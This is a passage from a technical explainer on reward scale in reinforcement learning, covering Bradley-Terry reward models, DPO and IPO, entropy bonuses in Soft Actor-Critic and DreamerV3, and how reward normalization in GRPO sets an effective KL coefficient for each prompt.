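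The result requires a known noise level. If κ is a labeller's consistency, the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ is σ(κ·(r(y₁) − r(y₂))). The choices then reveal κ·r, and the usual Bradley-Terry fit sets κ to 1 by convention. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate κ for each crowdworker along with the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving every κ leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data determine the workers' relative consistency but not the overall scale, which the paper sets by fixing the rewards' root-mean-square at 1. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) treats the scale as arbitrary and sets the reward's standard deviation to 0.05, a value chosen by experiment.

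Skalse and colleagues also warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Shejole and colleagues describe a model that replaces σ with the normal cumulative distribution function, Φ(κ·gap/√2). If labellers behave that way with κ = 1, true gaps of 1 and 3 produce preferences of 76.0% and 98.3%. A Bradley-Terry fit to each pair then gives gaps of 1.15 and 4.06, so even their ratio is wrong, at 3.5 instead of 3.

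### Same values, different noise

Suppose two groups of labellers both value the better of two responses 1 point above the worse one. One group reads carefully (κ = 2) and chooses the better response 88.1% of the time. The other group hurries (κ = 0.5) and chooses it 62.2% of the time. A developer who fits a separate reward model to each group's choices gets reward gaps of 2 and 0.5 between the responses. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the better response 10% of the time, training on the first reward model raises that to 45.1%, and training on the second raises it to 15.5%. To get the first policy from the hurried group's labels, the developer would have to lower β to 0.25.

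If the developer instead pools equal numbers of labels from both groups, 75.2% favour the better response, the fitted gap is 1.11, and the policy gives the better response 25.2% of the time. With three responses, each worth 1 point more than the last, the pooled labels don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Neighbouring responses have log-odds of 1.11, so the model predicts log-odds of 2.21 between the best and worst, but the pooled labels give only 1.79. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that in such cases the fit minimizes the mismatch between actual and predicted preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The fitted gap between best and worst is therefore near 2.21 if the dataset mostly compares neighbours, and near 1.79 if it mostly compares the best with the worst.

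The scale can change even when no person labels anything. Some developers build comparisons by pairing a preferred response from a good generator with a rejected one from a bad generator. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the two generators sample independently, the fitted score is log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the good and bad generators produce the response. If the good generator writes response A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the bad one does the reverse, the gap between the scores of A and B is log 16, or 2.77. If the developer replaces the bad generator with a better one that writes each response half the time, the gap falls to log 4, or 1.39.

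Noise also varies between prompts. Labellers may agree more about arithmetic than about poems, which gives arithmetic a larger reward scale and therefore a smaller effective KL coefficient. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software agents partly on comparisons of their own attempts, fits Bradley-Terry scores separately for each task. It treats the scores as comparable only within a task and standardizes them before use.

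In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a reward model that infers a user's tastes from a few comparisons and then scores responses for that user. They found that the learned rewards could differ vastly in scale between users, which made it harder to train one policy for everyone. They say that binary comparisons inherently lack information about scale. This is consistent with the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, because Poddar and colleagues define each user's labels as a fixed ordering without noise, and under the theorems such labels leave the scale undetermined.

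To remedy this, they use predicted preference probabilities as rewards, which keeps every reward between 0 and 1. This evens out differences in scale more when the reward gaps are large. If each response's reward is its probability of beating the other, gaps of 20 and 5 become 1.00 and 0.99. The gaps of 2 and 0.5 from the two groups above become 0.76 and 0.24, which is still a ratio of about three to one.

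### Unanimous labels

If every labeller prefers y to y′, the best-fitting reward gap between y and y′ is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the optimal policy then never produces y′, whatever the KL coefficient. Small samples are often unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer y, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Near-unanimous agreement makes the gap large but finite. The gap is the log-odds of agreement, so going from 99% to 99.9% widens it as much as going from 50% to 91%.

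A neural network shares its parameters across many pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can limit the gaps. But if the network is large enough to order every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss, so no finite scale minimizes it. The fitted scale then depends on when training stops. For a single gap g that starts at 0, the gradient is 1 − σ(g), which shrinks roughly like e⁻ᵍ. Under gradient descent, g therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, and training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to g.

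Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, keeps the gap finite. In a simplified version, the developer adds (λ/2)·g² to the loss of a unanimous pair, and the gap settles at 3.36 for λ = 0.01 and at 5.24 for λ = 0.001. Although the labels are identical in both cases, the optimal policy with β = 1 and the same 10% reference probability gives the better response 76% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second.

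Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this incomplete fit is useful. An exact fit to the labels would require infinite reward gaps, but reward models in practice learn finite ones, which keep the policy closer to the reference.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted preferences that drift to 100% as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models. To control the size of the gaps more directly, it adds a KL term to the reward model's own training loss. This term keeps the best fit finite and slows the growth of the gap at high confidence.

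Others measure calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 73% confidence are right 73% of the time. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on ordinary users' conversations, then fits confidence = σ(a·gap + b) to half of a benchmark's pairs. On the other half, confidence and accuracy differed by 2.76 percentage points on average. The fitted a corrects the reward's scale, since multiplying the scores by it restores the Bradley-Terry units for that benchmark. But a single a can't correct scales that differ between prompts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to predict a distribution over quality ratings, and reports a calibration error of 5.18%, against 26.72% for a baseline. The two papers' figures aren't comparable, because the second groups the ratings into bad, normal and good before measuring the error.

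These benchmarks test whether the model picks the response marked as better. A model can do well on them and still wrongly estimate how many people would prefer each response.

### Is there a natural scale?

One training objective does single out the Bradley-Terry units. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, propose that where people's tastes differ, a model should give each answer as often as people prefer it. They call this preference matching. To achieve it, they replace the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, and maximize

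E[r(y)] − Σ π(y)·log π(y)

With an entropy coefficient of 1, the optimal policy is π(y) = exp(r(y))/Σ exp(r(y′)), by the same argument that gave the tilting formula, but without the reference policy. For two responses, this equals the Bradley-Terry probability. If 73% of people prefer tea to coffee, the model suggests tea 73% of the time. Doubling the reward would raise this to 88%, so the match with people's preferences depends on both the reward's scale and the entropy coefficient.

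Xiao and colleagues also prove that no essentially different bonus would work. Suppose the bonus R(π(y)) depends on a response's own probability, and the optimum must match the preferences for every possible reward. Then R must satisfy π·R″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0, whose solutions are R = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same amount to every policy's score, so only −log π, whose average is the entropy, affects the optimum.

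Training with an ordinary KL penalty makes the policy match preferences only in special cases, such as when β = 1 and the reference policy gives all responses equal probability. If the reference policy suggests tea 10% of the time, training with β = 1 raises that to only 23%, short of the desired 73%. Setting β to 0.313 would give 73% here, but other prompts would need other values.

Matching also makes sense only if labellers disagree because their tastes differ. If 27% of labellers choose a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, the matching policy gives that answer 27% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore exclude questions with a single correct answer.

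The method also has trouble with the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. If they all had the same reward, one good answer would need a reward about 108 points higher to get half the probability. In the paper's tests, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way produced unreadable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, was 2,344, against about 7 with a KL penalty. A 7-billion-parameter model did much better, with a perplexity of 7.15, against 5.48 with the penalty.

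The researchers therefore heavily penalized meaningless responses and matched the policy to the reward model's preferences only among the remaining responses. This reduced the KL divergence between the policy and those preferences from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model and from 2.23 to 1.57 for the larger one, so neither model matched the preferences exactly.

### What β fixes in DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They take the tilting formula, solved for the reward as in the previous section, and put it into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant for each prompt cancels:

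loss = −log σ(β·[log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))])

The policy itself now defines the reward, so there is no separate reward to rescale, and β sets how far the policy moves for a given level of agreement among labellers. A 73% preference still requires a gap of 1 inside σ, so the log-odds between the two responses must move by 1/β from their value under the reference policy. The odds change by a factor of e², or about 7.4, at β = 0.5 and by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at β = 0.1.

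If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with the same β and a reward in Bradley-Terry units. If a developer halves that reward before reinforcement learning and uses β = 0.1, the matching β in DPO is 0.2. So the two methods' β values are comparable only if the reward is still in Bradley-Terry units.

DPO also has no underfitted reward model to limit the effect of unanimous labels. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) notes that with such labels, β can slow the policy's approach to the extreme solution but can't change the solution it approaches. Stopping early helps, but the result then depends again on the length of training.

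Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed an alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that each labelled pair then has the same target, a shift of 1/(2β) in the log-odds. Even a unanimous preference moves the policy only that far. With β = 1, the better response in the earlier example rises from 10% to 15.5%, and with β = 0.1 it rises to 94.3%. A 73% preference, averaged over many labels, shifts the log-odds by 0.23/β, compared with 1/β in DPO, so the same β keeps the policy closer to the reference in IPO.

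## Entropy bonuses: scale decides how randomly an agent acts

A robot that learns to walk from scratch has no reference policy worth staying close to. It does need variety early in training, because an agent that settles on the first gait that earns any reward may never try a better one. Many methods therefore pay the agent for acting randomly. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced a popular one, which maximizes

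J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·(rₜ + α·H(π(·|sₜ)))]

H is the policy's entropy. Preference matching uses the same bonus, but here it is added at every step. Entropy is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and log n if it picks evenly among n actions. The entropy temperature α is the reward added per nat of entropy. From here on, u stands for an action, because a is already the scale of the reward.

As with the KL penalty, training on a·r at temperature α has the same optimum as training on r at temperature α/a. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore leave α out of their formulas and scale the reward instead.

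For a single decision, the optimal policy π(u) is again proportional to exp(r(u)/α). Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and α = 0.1.

| Reward multiplied by | Effective temperature | Action worth 1 | Action worth 0.9 | Action worth 0 | Average reward in original units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 44.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% | 0.798 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.003% | 0.973 |
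| 10 | 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 1.000 |

At the original scale, the agent often takes the second-best action, which only slightly lowers its reward, and almost never takes the worst one. With rewards a tenth as large, it takes the worst action about one time in six. The ranking of the actions is the same in every row, though. In a single decision, the action with the highest reward is the most likely at any scale.

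### Several steps

That guarantee disappears when one action leads to further choices, because the bonus also pays for randomness later on. The soft Bellman equation keeps track of this:

Q(s,u) = r(s,u) + γ·E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α·log Σ exp(Q(s,u)/α)

π(u|s) = exp((Q(s,u) − V(s))/α)

Q(s,u) is the value of taking action u in state s, including all later rewards and bonuses, and V(s) is the value of being in s. The ordinary Bellman equation replaces the second line with V(s) = max_u Q(s,u). The soft version adds value for having alternatives. For example, if n actions are all worth q, then V = q + α·log n. Multiplying both r and α by a multiplies every Q and V by a and leaves π unchanged, so the policy again depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature.

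Suppose an agent must choose between two routes, with no discounting and α = 0.1. The direct route gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other gives a reward of 0.8 and then leads to a choice of ten equivalent actions, each of which gives no reward and ends the episode. Those ten actions add 0.1·log 10 = 0.23, so the second route has a soft value of 1.03.

| Reward multiplied by | Soft value, direct route | Soft value, route with ten endings | Probability of the route with ten endings |
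|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 89% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 58% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 15% |
| 10 | 10.00 | 8.23 | 0.000002% |

The agent prefers the lower-reward route until the multiplier exceeds (log 10)/2, or about 1.15. At the original scale, the direct route is the most likely complete path, at 42%, compared with 6% for each of the other ten. But those ten paths share a first step, so the agent is more likely to take that step than the direct route.

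Removing the randomness after training doesn't fix this. Haarnoja and colleagues usually got higher returns when they evaluated their agents with the policy's average action instead of a random sample. But in the two-route example, an agent that always takes its most likely action at the original scale would still earn 0.8 when it could have earned 1.

*Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* (2023) analyses a general version of this example and argues that the number of actions is often an arbitrary choice by whoever built the environment, so an agent shouldn't prefer a room because it has ten buttons that do the same thing. It proposes dividing the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions there, which makes the largest possible bonus α everywhere. The second route is then worth 0.9, and the agent takes the direct one two times out of three. Scaling the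 reward can still change which route the agent prefers, but the switch now happens at a multiplier of 0.5 instead of 1.15.

Another option is a KL penalty toward the uniform policy. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* that maximizing entropy is the special case of a KL penalty whose reference policy is uniform. The two differ by log n, where n is the number of available actions, because KL(π‖uniform) = log n − H(π). This difference can be ignored only if it adds up to the same total for every policy, and in the two-route example the totals differ. With the KL penalty, the ten equivalent endings add nothing, so the direct route is better at every reward scale.

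Even then, other reversals are possible. If one of the ten endings pays 0.5 and the rest pay 0, the second route is worth 1.08 under the KL version at the original scale, more than the direct route's 1. Dividing all rewards by 10 changes these values to 0.086 and 0.1, which makes the direct route better. At a low scale the agent's later choices are nearly random, so it would seldom pick the good ending.

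### Reward scale in Soft Actor-Critic

Soft Actor-Critic, or SAC, trains one network, the critic, to estimate Q and another, the actor, to approximate the policy proportional to exp(Q/α). Haarnoja and colleagues tested it on simulated robots learning to move. They absorbed the temperature into the reward and reported that the reward scale was the only setting they had to tune for each task. They multiplied the rewards by 5 for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, by 20 for one humanoid and by 10 for another, which is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and using temperatures of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1.

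They also varied the reward scale on Ant. With small rewards, the policy stayed nearly uniform and performed badly. With large rewards, the robot learned quickly at first, but the policy soon became almost deterministic and got stuck in poor behaviour. An intermediate scale gave faster learning and a better final result.

Only the failure with small rewards happens because the optimal policy changes. When the entropy bonus is much larger than the reward, the best policy is nearly uniform. With large rewards, the optimal policy is close to that of the original task, and its expected reward on that task can't fall as the scale grows. The robot must therefore have done worse with large rewards because it stopped exploring before it found a good gait.

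### Letting the algorithm choose the temperature

The same group soon removed the need to tune the scale by hand. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) gives two reasons why a fixed temperature is hard to choose. Rewards differ in size between tasks, and they also grow during training as the policy improves. The paper therefore sets a minimum for the entropy and lets the temperature follow from it:

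maximize E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[−log π(uₜ|sₜ)] ≥ H̄ at every step t

H̄ is the target entropy. The policy's entropy must be at least H̄ on average over states, so the policy can be more random where the best action is unclear and less random where one action is clearly better.

To solve the problem, the paper starts at the last step, where the constrained maximum equals

min over α ≥ 0 of max over π of E[r] + α·(H(π) − H̄)

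For a fixed α, the inner maximization is the ordinary entropy-bonus problem, because α·H̄ is the same for all policies, so the temperature is the multiplier on the constraint. The derivation then works backward one step at a time, using a soft Q that already includes the solution for the later steps.

That would give a separate temperature for each step. The practical algorithm keeps a single α and, after each update of the critic and actor, takes one gradient step to reduce

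J(α) = α·(H(π) − H̄)

The slope is H(π) − H̄, so if the policy is more random than the target, α falls and the policy becomes greedier. If it is less random, α rises. The convergence guarantee for this kind of alternating update assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but the researchers found that the update worked in practice. Across their benchmark tasks, the automatic version performed well without the per-task tuning that the fixed version needed.

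Like a KL budget, an entropy constraint keeps the reward's scale from changing the trained policy. In the three-action example, the policy at the original scale has an entropy of 0.583 nats. If we make that the target, α settles at 0.01, 0.1 or 1 when the reward is multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10, and the best action has a probability of 73.1% each time.

Early training still depends on the scale. The official code starts α at 1 whatever the rewards are and adjusts its logarithm, with a suggested learning rate of 3·10⁻⁴. If Adam moves that logarithm by about the learning rate at each update, a tenfold change in α takes roughly 7,700 updates. Until α has adjusted, the agent may train at a temperature far too high or too low for its rewards.

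The developer must also choose the target entropy. The paper sets it to minus the number of action dimensions, so HalfCheetah, which has six, gets −6. The target can be negative because these actions are continuous, and a uniform distribution over an interval of width w has an entropy of log w, which is negative when w is less than 1. If an action can range from −1 to 1, its maximum entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and a target of −1 corresponds to spreading the action evenly over about 18% of that range.

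This rule removes the dependence on the reward's units but adds one on the action's units. *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* considers an action that ranges only from −0.005 to 0.005. The maximum entropy over that range is log 0.01 = −4.6, so no policy can reach the target of −1, and α grows without limit. In the paper's robot tests, an unreachable target like this led to very high temperatures and a failure to learn.

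The paper proposes setting the target entropy a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest reasonable entropy to the uniform policy's entropy. The default fraction, about 0.77, gives roughly the same target as the original rule when actions range from −1 to 1. If the action's units change, the target shifts to match, provided the developer restates the lowest reasonable entropy in the new units.

### Pay for longer episodes

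The agent stops receiving entropy bonuses when the episode ends. If the entropy is positive, the bonus works like the positive constant in the exit example at the start, so the agent gains by staying. This effect matters more when the rewards are smaller.

*Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* gives a formula for a simple case without discounting. One action exits, n others lead back to the same state, and every action gives the same negative reward r. The optimal policy exits with probability 1 − n·exp(r/α). With ten looping actions, α = 0.1 and r = −0.3, the agent exits with probability 50% at each step. Doubling the reward to −0.6 raises this to 98%. Halving the original reward to −0.15 makes the formula negative, so there is no optimum, because another loop always adds more entropy bonus than it subtracts in reward.

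A grid experiment in the same paper fits this arithmetic. The agent lost 1 point per step until it reached the far corner of an n-dimensional grid. With α = 0.4, the expected time to get there became very long in more than six dimensions. The agent can move in two directions along each dimension, so the entropy bonus for a completely random step is 0.4·log 12 = 0.99 in six dimensions and 0.4·log 14 = 1.06 in seven. From seven dimensions on, the bonus for wandering can therefore exceed the 1-point penalty. With the temperature adjusted for the number of actions, the agent stayed fairly close to the shortest path.

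Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, studied the effect in SAC and named it reward inflation. In their simplest task, the agent starts at the left end of a chain of five positions, loses 0.05 per step and finishes when it reaches the right end. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only values of at least 0.8 move it right. A uniformly random policy has an entropy of log 2, which at α = 0.2 adds 0.14 per step, so the agent gains about 0.09 net on each step.

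In their tests, SAC with this fixed α hardly ever finished the chain. With automatic temperature tuning it learned to, but slowly, because α first had to fall far enough for the bonus to drop below the step penalty of 0.05. Multiplying the rewards by 3 would also have removed the incentive to stay, since the penalty for each step would then be 0.15 and the bonus at most 0.14.

They also saw the problem on a standard benchmark, a two-legged robot that earns up to 300 points for walking to a distant goal and loses 100 if it falls. After about 1 million training steps, the robot began doing the splits and staying still on the ground. It didn't fall, so the episode ran to its limit of 1,600 steps and the robot kept collecting bonuses. By about 1.2 million training steps, the automatic rule had lowered α enough that the bonuses faded, but at 2 million the robot was still struggling to recover.

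When the entropy is negative, the bonus becomes a penalty on each further step, which gives the agent a reason to end the episode early. This is normal late in training with SAC, whose usual entropy target is negative. On a task with six action dimensions, a policy at the target of −6 loses 6α per step, although α may be tiny by then. Changing the action's units also shifts the bonus. For example, doubling the numbers that encode a six-dimensional action adds 6·log 2 = 4.16 nats to the entropy of every policy. At a fixed α, this adds a constant 4.16α per step, which matters if the agent can influence when the episode ends.

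Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. SAC uses entropy both when the actor updates its choice in the current state and when the critic adds up future bonuses. The first remedy, SACLite, keeps only the actor's use of entropy. The second, SACZero, keeps both but subtracts a running average from the critic's bonuses, so that an average step gets nothing extra. Both learned well on the chain, even with α fixed. Both also recovered quickly from the bad behaviour on the walking task, and SACLite did best on a harder version with obstacles.

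In a version of the chain that never ends, all three methods reached the best possible result, as the theory predicts. But SAC also did much worse than SACLite on two robot-arm tasks without early endings, pushing a box and picking one up. SACZero matched SACLite on the pushing task, which suggests that SAC did worse there because the critic had to keep relearning the average bonus as α fell. On the picking task, SACZero did better than SAC but worse than SACLite, so the bonuses probably also steered the arm toward states that had little to do with the task.

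The case against future bonuses is weaker on other tasks. On Hopper, Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the tasks SAC became known for, the three methods performed about equally, except that SACZero did better on HalfCheetah. On eight other control tasks, SACLite was much better than SAC on three and about the same on five. So dropping the future bonuses rarely hurt, at least in continuous control.

Lowering the initial temperature α from 1 to 0.1 was a less reliable fix. It helped SAC on the walking task but not on the pushing task, and it made SACLite worse on the obstacle course, which seems to require the extra exploration.

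SACLite's policy still depends on the reward's scale, because the actor weighs Q against α in each state. But Q no longer includes a bonus for later randomness. In the two-route example, Q would be 1 for the direct route and 0.8 for the other, so the direct route would be more likely at any scale.

### Normalized returns with a fixed coefficient

More recent agents often fix the entropy coefficient and standardize the rewards instead. DreamerV3, a Google DeepMind agent, learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on episodes that the model imagines. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, used it with one set of hyperparameters on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, robot control and *Minecraft*. The entropy coefficient was 3·10⁻⁴ throughout. To make that possible, the actor divides each advantage by

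max(1, S)

where S is a running average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch. Using percentiles keeps a few exceptionally good episodes from shrinking everything else. The entropy bonus appears only in the actor's update, as in SACLite, so the critic never counts future randomness as part of a state's value.

The formula removes the dependence on scale only for large returns. If the returns span a range of 5 and a developer multiplies the rewards by 10, S rises from 5 to 50 and the policy is trained on the same advantages as before. If they span a range of 0.05, the agent divides by 1 both before and after the change, because 0.05 and 0.5 are both below the threshold. The entropy bonus then has a tenth of its previous weight relative to the reward.

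Hafner and colleagues deliberately did not scale up small returns. An agent that has not yet found a rare reward has returns near 0, and the small differences between them are mostly errors in its predictions. Dividing the returns by their range would magnify those errors until they outweighed the entropy bonus, and exploration would stall. They also tried a fixed entropy target, as in SAC, and found that the agent explored slowly when rewards were rare and converged to lower scores when rewards were frequent.

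Exploration was meant to depend on how often rewards arrive but not on their units. Return size alone can't separate the two, because rare rewards and rewards in small units both produce small returns. The threshold of 1 is a conventional way to separate them, so a designer whose rewards are all around 0.01 still has to rescale them.

DreamerV3 also addresses the trouble that value networks have with large returns. Its critic predicts probabilities for a set of exponentially spaced values instead of a single number, so the size of its gradients doesn't depend on the size of the returns. DreamerV3's strong results come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the return normalization contributed.

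Its successor, Dreamer 4, has no entropy bonus in its policy objective. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained the policy to imitate recorded behaviour, so it didn't have to discover everything by acting randomly. They then improved it with reinforcement learning under a penalty of 0.3·KL(π‖π_prior), where π_prior is a frozen copy of the imitating policy.

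A fixed KL coefficient would normally bring back the dependence on reward scale. Dreamer 4 avoids this because its policy update uses only the sign of each advantage. The update makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and gives the two groups equal total weight. Multiplying the rewards by any positive number, however small, does not change the signs, so no threshold is needed. The drawback is that an advantage of 0.01 that is mostly prediction error has as much influence as an advantage of 10 with the same sign.

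## Normalizing one reward during training

Most training code rescales the reward before the policy update, often in a line or two that the developer considers a minor detail. By the test for scale, dividing every term of the objective by the same positive number doesn't change the optimum, but dividing only the reward, or using different divisors for different prompts, can change it.

### What the code divides by

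| The code divides the reward by | If the reward is the only term | If a KL penalty or entropy bonus stays undivided |
|---|---|---|
| A constant fixed before training | Only the optimizer's steps change | The constant sets the effective coefficient once |
| Running statistics | Only the optimizer's steps change | The effective coefficient drifts with the statistics |
| Nothing, but it clips large rewards | The objective changes | The objective changes |
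| The standard deviation of the batch | Almost only the optimizer's steps change | The effective coefficient drifts from batch to batch |
| The standard deviation of one prompt's responses | Some prompts count for more than others | Each prompt gets its own effective coefficient |

Reward normalization has been part of modern learning from human feedback from the start. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and robot tasks using people's comparisons of short clips, and they kept the learned reward at zero mean and a constant standard deviation. Ziegler and colleagues instead measured the standard deviation on the starting model's text. If it is 3, dividing the reward by it and training with β = 0.1 has the same optimum as training on the raw reward with β = 0.3.

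PopArt (van Hasselt et al., 2016) trains a value network to predict the normalized return (G − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and spread of the returns. When μ or σ changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer to keep its predictions in the original units exactly the same. For example, if μ is 0 and σ rises from 10 to 100, a predicted return of 50 goes from 5 to 0.5 in normalized units, and the last layer's weights shrink tenfold. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted value ranks the actions the same way in either unit, so for this agent PopArt affects only the optimizer. If the policy update also combines normalized advantages with an entropy bonus whose coefficient α is fixed, as DreamerV3's does for large returns, the effective temperature is α·σ.

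Unlike rescaling, clipping can make unequal rewards equal. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent clipped rewards to between −1 and 1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and the first ghost 200, so the agent gets 1 for either and has little reason to chase ghosts. The scale of the rewards before clipping also matters. Rewards of 0.5 and 3 become 0.5 and 1, but if a developer first multiplies them by 10, both become 1.

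Dividing by a batch's standard deviation applies the same divisor to every prompt in an update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that this has long been the usual way to normalize advantages. Adam cancels most of the effect of this division, but not all of it, because the divisor changes between updates and depends slightly on which responses are in the batch.

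### The place of the KL penalty

Let ℓ(y) stand for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), whose average under π is KL(π‖π_ref). Code can combine the penalty with a normalized reward in three ways.

| Quantity to maximize, on average | Effective KL coefficient | Effect of doubling the reward |
|---|---|---|
| (r − β·ℓ)/σ, with σ from the batch | β | The better responses become more likely |
| r/σ − β·ℓ, with σ from the batch | β·σ, the same for all prompts | None |
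| r/σ − β·ℓ, with σ from the prompt's own responses | β·σ, different for each prompt | None |

In the first row, the penalty is inside the reward before normalization, so both are scaled by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. The normalization steadies the updates but does not correct a reward in the wrong units. It can also cause a numerical problem if the code divides by the spread of each prompt's own responses. The tilting formula implies that at the optimum r − β·ℓ equals β·log Z, which is the same for every response to a prompt. The spread therefore shrinks toward 0 as training succeeds, and dividing by it magnifies any remaining noise.

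Meta's Llama 2 chat models (2023) follow the second row. Meta whitened the reward model's scores, shifting and scaling them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, before subtracting the KL penalty. One reason it gave was to balance the scores with the penalty. The coefficient, 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, is therefore the penalty per nat in standard deviations of the score, whatever units the reward model uses. In the original units, the effective coefficient changes with the spread of the scores, so if the spread halves during training, the coefficient halves too.

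The third case is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It normalizes the reward across the responses to each prompt and adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, so normalizing the reward doesn't rescale the penalty.

Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss also changes its gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two estimates of KL(π‖π_ref), summed over tokens. The first is ℓ, and the second is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π. The second estimate has the same average as the first and is usually less noisy.

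| Estimate | In the reward | Directly in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ | Correct gradient; stable | Average gradient of 0; often unstable |
| ρ − 1 − log ρ | Wrong gradient; training collapsed | Gradient of a token-level KL(π_ref‖π); stable |

In the top right cell, raising β adds noise without restraining the policy, because the penalty's gradient averages to zero. GRPO uses the bottom right cell. In the researchers' tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at β = 0.05, putting ℓ in the reward beat GRPO's arrangement by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike the training data. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so they isolate the effect of the penalty's form and place.

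### A different coefficient for each prompt

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G responses and gives each one the advantage

A = (r − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then maximizes, roughly, E[A] − β·KL. Multiplying this by σ gives E[r] − μ − β·σ·KL, and μ doesn't affect the optimum because the update treats it as a constant. So the policy trains on the original reward with a coefficient of β·σ, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, observe for large groups. If someone doubles the reward, σ doubles as well, and the advantages stay the same.

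For a reward of 1 or 0 and a success rate of p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 0.0995 for one it solves 1% of the time, so the harder prompt gets about a fifth as much restraint. A prompt the model solves 99% of the time gets the same restraint as one it solves 1% of the time.

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows how dividing rewards by the starting policy's σ changes the distance that the policy moves when β is large. With raw rewards, KL(π_ref‖π) at the optimum is about p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is about 25 times as large for the prompt solved half the time as for the one solved 1% of the time. After the division, it is about 1/(2β²) for both.

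The small groups used in practice weaken the effect considerably. In a group of 8, a prompt with a 1% success rate yields no correct answer 92% of the time. All the advantages are then 0, so only the KL penalty affects the update. When the group contains a correct answer, its measured standard deviation is at least 0.33, far above the true 0.0995.

An identity that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove makes the correction easy to calculate. If k of the G responses are correct, the GRPO update is the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G, times a difference between two average gradients, one that makes the correct responses more likely and one that does the same for the wrong responses. The exact gradient of the success rate is p(1 − p) times the expected value of the same difference. Dividing one by the other gives an effective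 coefficient of β·p(1 − p)/E[σ], where E[σ] is the average standard deviation over random groups. With β = 1:

| Success rate | Groups of 2 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.300 |
| 1% | 1.000 | 0.383 | 0.148 | 0.099 |

With groups of 8, the KL penalty restrains the policy on a prompt solved 1% of the time 71% as strongly as on one solved half the time, rather than a fifth as strongly. With groups of 2, it restrains the policy equally on both. Group size affects how much compute training uses and, when there is a KL penalty, also helps determine the final policy.

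### Where the success rate settles

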